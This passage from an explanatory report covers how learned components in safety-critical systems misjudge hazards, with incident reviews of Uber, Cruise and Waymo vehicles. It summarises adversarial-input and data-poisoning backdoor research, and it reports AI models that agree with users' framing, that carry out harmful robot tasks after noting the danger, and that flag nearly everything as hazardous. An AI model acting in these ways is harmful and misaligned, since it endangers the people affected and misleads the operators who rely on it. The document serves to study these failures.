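The training penalty is averaged over all recordings, so rare hazards have little effect on it. Suppose developers have 100,000 recordings from the reactor, ten of which contain a real over-pressure. If the classifier's confidence in "over-pressure" is only 0.01 for those ten, each adds a penalty of 4.6, and together they add 0.00046 to the average. Suppose also that the classifier could catch all ten only by lowering its confidence in "normal" from 0.999 to 0.99 on the other recordings. This would add about 0.009 to the average, twenty times as much, so training settles on the version that misses every hazard.

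*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found, using mathematics and simulated data, that as one class became rarer, the classifier's stated probabilities became more inflated and its calibration got worse.

Interlocks make the shortage of data worse. A trip shuts the reactor down at its pressure limit, so the plant has no recordings of what happens beyond it. More generally, the Bureau of Indian Standards notes that safety rules that apply while developers collect data also limit what a model can learn about unsafe situations.

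Developers can give hazards more weight in training. If they count each over-pressure event a thousand times, missing all ten carries a penalty of 0.46, enough to reverse the balance in the example. But the classifier still has only ten events to learn from, and it may learn their accidental details. Simulation can supply many more, including events too dangerous to stage. The Bureau of Indian Standards wants developers to show that a simulation matches reality before they rely on it. This is hardest for events that nobody has recorded.

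### Errors that last

A camera may take 30 images a second, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may also miss them in the next, because the misses are not independent. If they were, a detector that misses 20% of pedestrians in any one image would have a 0.2³⁰ chance of missing the same person 30 times in a row, or about one in 10²¹.

But the misses are not independent, because fog and clothing don't change from one image to the next. In the extreme case, the detector always misses one person in five, perhaps because of a dark coat, and always sees the rest. It then misses 20% of people in any one image and 20% over the whole second. A test on single images can't distinguish this detector from one that misses 20% of people independently in each image.

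The reactor classifier has the same weakness in a stronger form. If each input covers ten minutes of readings and a new reading arrives every second, two successive inputs share 599 of their 600 readings, so ten outputs of "normal" in a row are hardly better evidence than one.

Software can also preserve an error after the model has stopped making it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that commercial cars commonly remember a detected sign until they have passed it. This makes the car less likely to miss a sign, since it needs to recognise the sign only once, but the car also remembers signs it detects by mistake.

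### Inputs designed to cause errors

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly to make a model fail. An image contains so many numbers that changes too small for people to notice can add up to a large change in the model's score. If each of 10,000 numbers changes by 0.01, and each affects a score by 0.05 per unit, the score moves by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5. That would overcome the reactor classifier's gap of 4 between "normal" and "over-pressure". Random noise rarely has this effect, because the many small changes it makes to the score mostly cancel out.

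A network's confidence does not reveal an adversarial attack. In the 2018 experiments by Hein and colleagues, ordinary networks had an average confidence of at least 99.9% on adversarial images, higher than on genuine ones.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers include such images in the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 adversarially trained models published between 2018 and 2024. The table gives averages for two sets of images, and its last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

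| Images | Models | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost by hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The attacks could change the brightness of each pixel by at most about 3% of its range for CIFAR-10 and 1.6% for ImageNet. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model classified only 75.3% of attacked images correctly. The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so a system that is never attacked may miss more hazards with the defence than without it.

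Real equipment is harder to attack than you would expect from these numbers, because the attacker usually can't edit the image inside the camera. Wang and colleagues tested published attacks that use stickers to hide traffic signs from cars, trying 30 combinations of attack, sign and car with four commercial car models. The stickers had no effect in 28 combinations, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that the cars remember signs they have recognised, so a sticker must work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign. Still, some attacks worked every time against certain functions, so a car can be vulnerable despite the low average.

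The Bureau of Indian Standards recommends judging the threat by considering the whole system, including the sensors, and who might want to attack it. It also warns that hardware failures or ordinary noise can noticeably shift a model's output, so some of this fragility matters even without attackers.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail whenever a chosen trigger appears and behave normally otherwise. The red patch in the driving experiment was such a trigger. For a safety system, the worrying triggers are those that make the model classify a hazard as safe.

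*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested backdoors in several kinds of classifier, using small images of handwritten digits and clothing. The trigger worked in 96.67% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 1.15 percentage points for digits and fell by at most 3.3 points for clothing. These models would probably pass an ordinary acceptance test, because it contains no triggers.

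A backdoor can make a detector report an object at the wrong size. *ShrinkBox* (2025) describes one that targets collision-warning systems that estimate the distance to another car from the height of the box the detector draws around it. A car that looks half as tall is about twice as far away. If the trigger shrinks the box, the detector still reports a car, but the warning system calculates too great a distance and may act too late.

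*BadDet+* (2026) suggests that some of these attacks are harder than the results on small images imply. It tested attacks meant to make object detectors overlook objects that carried a trigger. Poisoned data alone, even in larger amounts, was not enough across the detectors tested, and the attacker also had to interfere with the training procedure. This matters for deciding whom to guard against, because many people can contribute images to a dataset but far fewer control how a supplier trains its model. A company that installs a ready-made detector has to trust that supplier.

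### Bit flips

A learned model can also be wrong because of the hardware. Radiation or electrical noise can cause a soft error, in which a single bit in memory flips from 0 to 1 without damage to the chip. The effect depends on which bit flips. In a common 32-bit number format, flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to 1.7 × 10³⁸.

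If the enlarged weight feeds the score for "normal", that score can exceed all the others by so much that softmax produces "normal, 1.00". A check like the one that catches a cut wire on a pressure transmitter would accept this output, because it is in the right format and within the permitted range. A bit flip in a stored weight can affect every output until the computer reloads the model, while one during a calculation usually spoils a single output.

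The Bureau of Indian Standards cites research showing that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to soft errors such as bit flips, and says that engineers can sometimes identify the few vulnerable parts of a network. One method is fault injection, in which they deliberately change individual weights and record which changes alter the output. For a safety judgement, the changes to look for are those that turn "over-pressure" into "normal".

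## How do language models misjudge safety, and why are they believed?

Language models make confident errors like other learned components, but they also give reasons, which people find persuasive. The reactor's checker outputs a label and a number, while a language model that receives the same readings can write a paragraph that names a likely cause, explains why the alarm is probably false and recommends a bypass.

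### How a language model arrives at "safe"

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it scores each possible next token, much as a classifier scores its classes. If someone asks for a yes-or-no verdict on whether an action is safe, the answer depends on the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No".

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, traced how safety judgements form in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They built pairs of inputs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in one word or one small part of the image. In one pair, the picture shows a railing at a cliff edge, and the question changes from standing behind the railing to standing beyond it. In another, only the unsafe image shows a detergent pod on a child's saucer.

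For each of 60 image pairs, the researchers asked the models whether the situation was safe and separately asked them a factual question, such as whether the item on the saucer was a detergent pod. The three main models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, judged unsafe images to be safe 78 times. In 61 of those cases the same model answered the factual question correctly, so most of these errors were not failures of vision.

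The researchers copied internal values from one run of a model into another to find where the information got lost. Normally it moves from the changed part of the image to the text that follows, and then to the final token, where a single pattern of internal values sets the verdict. In the missed cases, too little of it passed from the image to the text. Strengthening that connection recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. The factual answer depends on a different internal pattern from the safety verdict, so an accurate description of a scene is poor evidence that the verdict took the description into account.

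### Reasons, wording and the user's opinion

A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its verdict, and the explanation may not describe how it reached that verdict. If the verdict comes first, the explanation can't have influenced it. Asking for the reasons first may not help much. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that control a simulated robot arm. The models normally chose their actions and then wrote a short comment on them. When the researchers asked for reasoning before the actions, the models caused harm in 41.0% of hazardous trials, compared with 39.5% without it.

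Rewording a task can reverse a model's safety judgement. In the same experiment, the researchers replaced the names of hazardous objects with vague descriptions such as "the brown shape". Of the tasks each model had refused under the original wording, GPT-6 Luna still refused only 36% and Kimi K3 only 17%. Three stronger models, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, still refused 92% to 100%.

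A model's judgement also depends on the context it is given. *Chemist Eye* (2025) tested where small vision-language models would send laboratory robots after an accident. LLaVA-7B chose well in 4 of 10 runs with little context, and in 10 of 10 when the researchers added structured information such as a list of available positions. Long conversations can also make models less reliable. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) cites a 39% fall in performance when a conversation runs over several turns.

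Models also tend to agree with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. An operator who asks "This is just the transmitter drifting again, isn't it?" may get a different answer from one who asks what could cause the reading. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had a language model try to persuade people, and dropped six questions on which the model most often gave in to the person instead.

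### Why training can reward a guess

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero. Training that rewards answers this way teaches the model to guess.

If a wrong answer instead costs c points, the average score for guessing is

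p − c(1 − p)

Suppose a model scores one point for a right answer, loses c points for a wrong one, and scores zero for declining to answer. Guessing then raises its expected score only when its probability of being right is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of nine points, that threshold is 90%. Wrongly calling a reactor safe might deserve a penalty of thousands of points, but a general-purpose model also answers questions about recipes and homework, so no single penalty is right for every question.

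Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. Raters who can't check the answers may prefer the one that sounds more certain, so training can reward confidence whether or not the facts support it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) tries to correct this by including calibration in the training reward.

### Recognising a hazard and acting on it

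The robot experiment by Chang and colleagues is the best evidence on current models. Each of its 91 scenes combines an instruction with a danger, such as closing a microwave while a cat sits in the door's path. None of the tasks can be finished safely, so the robot should decline. Each model attempted every scene with three different wordings, for 273 trials per model, and the simulator recorded whether the harmful situation occurred. Separately, the researchers showed each model the same scenes and instructions and asked whether following the instructions would be risky.

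| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% |
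| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% |

In the remaining trials the robot failed at the task. The last three models did little harm mainly because they failed so often.

A model that passes a questionnaire about hazards may still cause harm. In 48.7% of the harmful trials, the model's comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In 67.6% of Claude Fable 5.2's harmful trials, however, the comments noted a danger and the model went ahead anyway. In one case it put medicine next to a baby while "staying clear of the baby", which guards against a collision but not against poisoning. Across the twelve models, poisoning had the highest rate of harm, at 61.1% of trials, perhaps because putting down a closed bottle looks harmless.

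A reminder in the instructions that the people and animals were living beings raised refusals from 27.3% to 36.6%. That is a useful gain for one sentence, but it shows how much refusals depend on what someone remembered to write. Robot models that output movements directly, without text, almost never declined. Training one of them, π0.5, on demonstrations without hazards made it more capable and raised its harm rate from 19.0% to 34.6%.

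The simulator doesn't model heat or breakage, so "harm" means a dangerous arrangement of objects, such as a box of tissues on a lit burner. The tasks are domestic, so the rates can't be applied to a chemical plant.

### Models that warn about everything

The first column of the table covers only hazardous scenes, so a model that answered "risky" to every question would score 100%. Some models come close to that. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) tested two models on 355 pairs of construction images, with a worker inside an excavator's operating zone in one image and outside it in the other. InternVL3.5 answered "hazard" for all 710 images. Qwen2.5-VL flagged 84.5% of the workers in danger but also 74.1% of those who were not, and it got both images right in only 47 pairs. Its false alarms hardly depended on how far away the worker was, so the presence of a worker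 and an excavator seems to have determined most answers.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in 230 robot tasks. The ordinary language models it tested approved no unsafe tasks, a better record than the household results would suggest, but they held back so many safe ones that the researchers considered them impractical. In a plant, such a model would cause spurious trips, which usually tempt operators to switch the model off.

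Models that screen text for harmful content both flag harmless items and miss harmful ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven existing tests. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo also had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, which is another case of good average calibration hiding missed hazards.

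All six models were overconfident. Temperature scaling cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed none of their decisions, so OLMo would still have missed the same items. Hu also tested four guard models, which are trained specifically for this job. They raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated, but several missed more of the harmful content that fell outside their documented scope. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured how often guard models were wrong with more than 90% confidence, and found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate, had less reliable confidence estimates than a newer design.

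### Do newer models do better?

In the robot experiment, the strongest models of late 2026 were clearly safer than the cheaper ones, but they still caused harm in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of trials. Chang and colleagues note that cheaper models are more likely to control robots in practice. GPT-6 Luna recognised more hazards than GPT-6 Astra when asked, but caused far more harm when acting.

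A newer version of a model can also judge safety worse than an older one. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) described a building on fire and asked models which way to go, 100 times each. Every model chose the emergency exit in the simple version. When the description also mentioned important thesis documents elsewhere in the building, Gemini-2.0 Flash and GPT-5 still chose the exit every time, but the newer Gemini-2.5 Flash did so in only 67 runs. In 32 of the other 33, it sent the person to fetch the documents. These models are now old, but the result is a good reason to repeat safety tests after every update.

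Sometimes a newer model misses fewer harmful items mostly because it has a lower threshold for flagging them. In Hu's tests, gpt-5.4-mini missed 19.4% of harmful items, compared with 24.9% for the older gpt-4.1-mini, but its false alarm rate was also higher, at 9.7% compared with 5.7%.

### Plant faults and hazard analyses

A language model can correctly identify a fault in a plant and still recommend something dangerous. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises lost cooling in a reactor, then proposes an action that relies on a suspect flow reading or comes too late. The paper's framework for testing such advice rejects any proposal that fails one of its safety checks, however good the rest is. When the evidence is poor, it accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as answers, so a model doesn't have to guess.

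*OperAItor* (2026) describes a validator that simulates a proposed action before anyone carries it out, but warns that language-model agents can still misdiagnose a fault. A simulation that starts from the wrong diagnosis may approve the wrong action. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) questions how much the model contributes, since a plant may stay stable because of the short list of permitted actions and the screening around them.

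Engineers also use language models earlier, to help list what could go wrong with a design. This hazard analysis determines which interlocks a plant gets, so a hazard missing from the list may have no interlock at all. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, summarises several tests of such analyses:

- Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a language model's responses.
- Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on HAZOP, a method in which engineers go through a process asking what would happen if each quantity were too high, too low or absent. Only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.
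- Charalampidou and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 for STPA, a method that looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. About half of the results needed correction by an expert.

These tests date from 2023 to 2025, so current models may do better. The tests mostly measure the quality of what a model wrote. Omissions are harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of a new system's hazards.

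### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem the machine did not flag.

Controlled studies have found that AI assistance can make professionals perform worse. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

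*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found much less automation bias. Participants made an identification and then received AI advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

This is evidence against the idea that people believe whatever a machine tells them. But the participants had already committed to an answer, and *Trusting the Tool* lists that step as a way to reduce over-reliance. An operator who reads the model's explanation before looking at the gauges lacks this protection. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, whereas an operator who does nothing because the model output "normal" makes an error of omission.

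The effort needed to correct an AI seems to matter a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI favourably. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a language model's advice more credible. But *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the advice easy to check. At the reactor, an operator can check "the second pressure gauge shows a normal reading" in a few seconds. "This type of transmitter drifts in cold weather" is just as plausible, but the operator can't check it while the pressure is rising.

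### The competence shadow

Siddique argues that an AI-written hazard analysis can make the engineer who reviews it worse at finding what is missing. The paper proposes four mechanisms and gives a number for the share of the engineer's normal ability that remains under each.

| Mechanism | What happens to the review | Assumed share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | Hazards outside the AI's categories become harder to think of | 0.8 |
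| Attention allocation | Checking the AI's list takes time away from looking for other hazards | 0.3 |
| Confidence asymmetry | Engineers doubt and drop findings that the AI did not list | 0.7 |
| Time compression | Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

The model multiplies these shares, which leaves about 0.10. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The reviewing engineer then finds only 0.10 × 0.85, or about 8.6%, of the hazards that the AI missed:

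0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 ≈ 0.68

The reviewed analysis contains 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found without any help.

The equations are a formal model, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Siddique calls the numbers illustrative and says the conclusion holds for a wide range of values. With the same 85% and 65%, an engineer reviewing the AI's work finds fewer hazards than when working alone if less than about 67% of the engineer's ability remains. This condition is less extreme than 10%, but it is unknown whether real reviewers fall below it. Siddique also states that the AI would have to find at least 74% of hazards to avoid doing damage, but the paper's formula gives about 84%.

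The order of work makes a large difference in the model. If the engineer first completes an analysis alone and then asks the AI for gaps, the result is about 90%. If three engineers and the AI work separately and combine their lists, it is 88%. These figures are hard to compare because the second uses three people and subtracts something for blind spots they share with the AI. Still, the advice to write your own list first is easy to follow and consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

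### Errors in AI-written safety documents

A survey from autumn 2026 suggests that unreviewed AI text is already reaching workers. TRADESAFE, a US company that sells safety equipment, including devices that lock a machine's power off during maintenance, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 36% of them had personally seen an AI-generated safety document with an error such as an outdated requirement or a missing step. One in five had seen a bad outcome linked to such an error. Near misses were the most common, at 11%, and 3% reported a serious injury.

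The survey can't show how often AI-written documents cause accidents. It relies on workers' own accounts of what caused an incident, several workers may have seen the same one, and the 3% represents fewer than 20 people. It also doesn't give an error rate for documents written by people. TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in concern about workplace safety.

Among company leaders, 74% reported that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted documents before use, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Frontline workers may not see the review. It is harder to explain why safety professionals reported it least, since they would presumably often do the reviewing.

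SafetyNow's *When AI Writes The Safety Policy, Who Owns The Mistake?* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration warned Purolea Cosmetics Lab in April 2026 for using AI to write drug specifications and procedures without checking them. Trust in AI is high among the people who would do such checks. The Safety Mag's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption* reports that 70% of 1,008 safety professionals surveyed by the software company VelocityEHS in March 2026 trusted AI-generated insights to inform their safety decisions.

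### Is a human in the loop enough?

Companies often respond to these problems by having a person make the final decision. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) object that such oversight is only nominal if the reviewer lacks time, evidence or authority.

Even a reviewer who rejects most wrong advice may not protect an interlock well enough. Suppose the reactor's operator consults a language model at every high-pressure alarm and turns the bypass key if both agree that the alarm is false. If the model misjudges one real over-pressure in ten, and the operator accepts its wrong advice 9% of the time, as the public did in the identification experiment, the bypass defeats the trip in 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009 of real over-pressures. Adding the trip's own PFD of 0.0005 gives a total of about 0.0095, which reduces the vessel's protection from a factor of 2,000 to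 about 105.

The bypass would add more than another 0.0005 if the operator accepted wrong advice more than once in 200 times. HSE assumes one error in 100 for an operator under exceptionally good conditions. The calculation is also optimistic because it applies the same 9% to every case, although readings that mislead the model may mislead the operator too.

The operator would need enough time to check the model's advice before the vessel is in danger. If the pressure reaches a dangerous level in three minutes and a proper check takes five, the operator can only trust the advice or ignore it. Reviewers of documents have more time, but managers can cut it, as in Siddique's example of a safety analysis reduced from 40 hours to 24.

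The operator would also need information that the model did not use. If both rely on the same faulty transmitter, the operator's agreement is no further evidence that the model is right. A separate gauge helps, especially if the operator has to write down its reading and a provisional decision before seeing the model's advice.

Skill is the hardest of these to verify. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that decision-makers show they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the case for safety. They devised tests for this but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers. For example, an operator might have to predict what the temperature and the second gauge would do if the transmitter really had drifted.

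Operators will not learn this skill on the job, because real over-pressures reach the trip only once every five years. Meanwhile, they see the model give correct advice again and again. Kasneci and Kasneci call the resulting gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should "calibration debt". They offer it as a hypothesis and have not measured it, but it suggests that plants should have operators practise responding to wrong advice in a simulator, where they can discover the mistake without a real emergency.

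## What happened in real accidents and recalls?

Most of the documented cases involve driverless cars, because US agencies investigate their crashes and publish the companies' recall filings. A car's nearest equivalents to a simple interlock like a pressure trip are automatic emergency braking and fixed rules, such as the one that keeps the car stationary for a stopped school bus. In several of these cases, the software had detected the hazard, and the mistake came at a later step.

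### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data. The table condenses the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In the table, "other" means an object the system could not identify.

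| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
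| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

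The system first detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres from the point of impact. Gentle braking, at about 1.8 m/s², would have stopped the car in that distance. The system did not predict that she would walk into the car's path, so it didn't brake.

Software needs at least two positions to tell which way an object is moving. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so after each change it treated the woman as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in that lane would travel along it. The design also made no allowance for jaywalking, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

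The changing labels were a sign that the system was uncertain, but the software responded by deleting the data that could have shown where she was going.

### One second without braking

Uber had programmed the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. During that second the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the system did not alert them when the delay began. After the delay, the system braked hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

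The braking limits mattered too. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and its braking could grow by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Even without the delay, 1.2 seconds of braking under these limits would have reduced the speed by only

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s

or about 8 mph, so the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Tempe police calculated that the car itself could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22. This assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly, but it shows how much of the car's ability to stop Uber's software left unused.

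The NTSB doesn't specify which parts of Uber's software were learned. Object classifiers usually are learned, while people chose the delay, the braking limits and the rule about discarding earlier positions. The published timeline gives labels without confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether "bicycle" scored far above "other" or only slightly above it. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

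### Why the Volvo's own brakes did not act

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's installation switched both off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands.

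Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have acted 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 44 mph, and Volvo's pedestrian braking was designed to work only up to 43 mph.

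The other protection was the operator, who looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators. Uber had reduced the crew from two to one the previous autumn.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it left Volvo's braking on. Its engineers had removed both of the original obstacles by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and working with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes. They had also removed the delay, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase (from 5 to 20 m/s³), and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

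### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath it. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after such a collision, so the car moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

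The simplest protection after a collision is to stay still. The Cruise car was already in this safe state when a wrong judgement made it move again. The rule about pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, since a stopped car can cause another crash, but it relied on the software to identify the type of collision correctly.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not track her after the impact. The car stopped for good because it detected a slipping wheel, not because it detected someone underneath. People wrote the rule about pulling over, but pedestrian tracking almost certainly used learned components. Cruise's recall summary doesn't give the confidence the software assigned to a side impact. The company recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software to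 keep them stationary after a similar collision.

### Waymo's collisions with a pole and a towed truck

In May 2024 an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley at 8 mph while pulling over to collect a passenger. The car's sensors had detected the pole, but its software had in effect judged the pole safe to hit by giving it a low "damage score", which is an estimate of how much harm a collision would cause.

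A hard edge on the car's map, which is a fixed constraint, could have kept the car away from the pole whatever damage score the pole received. But the pole stood at road level with no kerb around it, and the map showed no hard edge there. Waymo recalled 672 cars, corrected the scoring of poles and added such edges to its maps. The damage score probably came from a learned component. Waymo didn't publish the pole's score or any confidence attached to it.

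An earlier case shows how one error can affect many cars. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within a few minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go. Both cars ran the same software, so the second offered no independent protection against the mistake. Waymo's recall covered 444 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). (NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, regulates car safety in the US.)

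### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars try not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes judged that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. The rule for staying stopped had in effect become:

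stay stopped = (bus lights flashing) AND NOT (car judges that it is blocking a priority vehicle)

This has the same form as the reactor trip that a "sensor fault" output can cancel. The path-clearing feature predated the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. The change was in the predictions that the priority rule relied on, so a reviewer who looked only at the rule would have found nothing new. Those predictions probably came from a learned component, while the choice between waiting and clearing the path looks like a written priority. Waymo doesn't specify either in its filing, which includes no confidence scores.

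The cars' ordinary collision avoidance stayed on, and Waymo reported 12 traffic citations but no collisions from this behaviour. By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that clearing the path no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus.

School officials in Austin, Texas, were not satisfied with Waymo's updates. The Robot Report describes a letter in which they counted 19 illegal passes during the school year, five of them after Waymo assured them it had updated the software. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

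A year later, regulators still doubted that the problem was solved. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after the update was complete. The agency opened a new review in November 2026 to find out why. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without a citation. The later incidents may also have a different cause from the one Waymo described.

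### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between the cones that marked a closed lane in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger from that day, who described the car accelerating to 70 mph in the construction lane while nobody answered his calls for help.

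Waymo gave two possible causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026): the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is probably an error of learned perception. The second could come from a learned component or a written rule, and the filing doesn't identify which or give any confidence scores.

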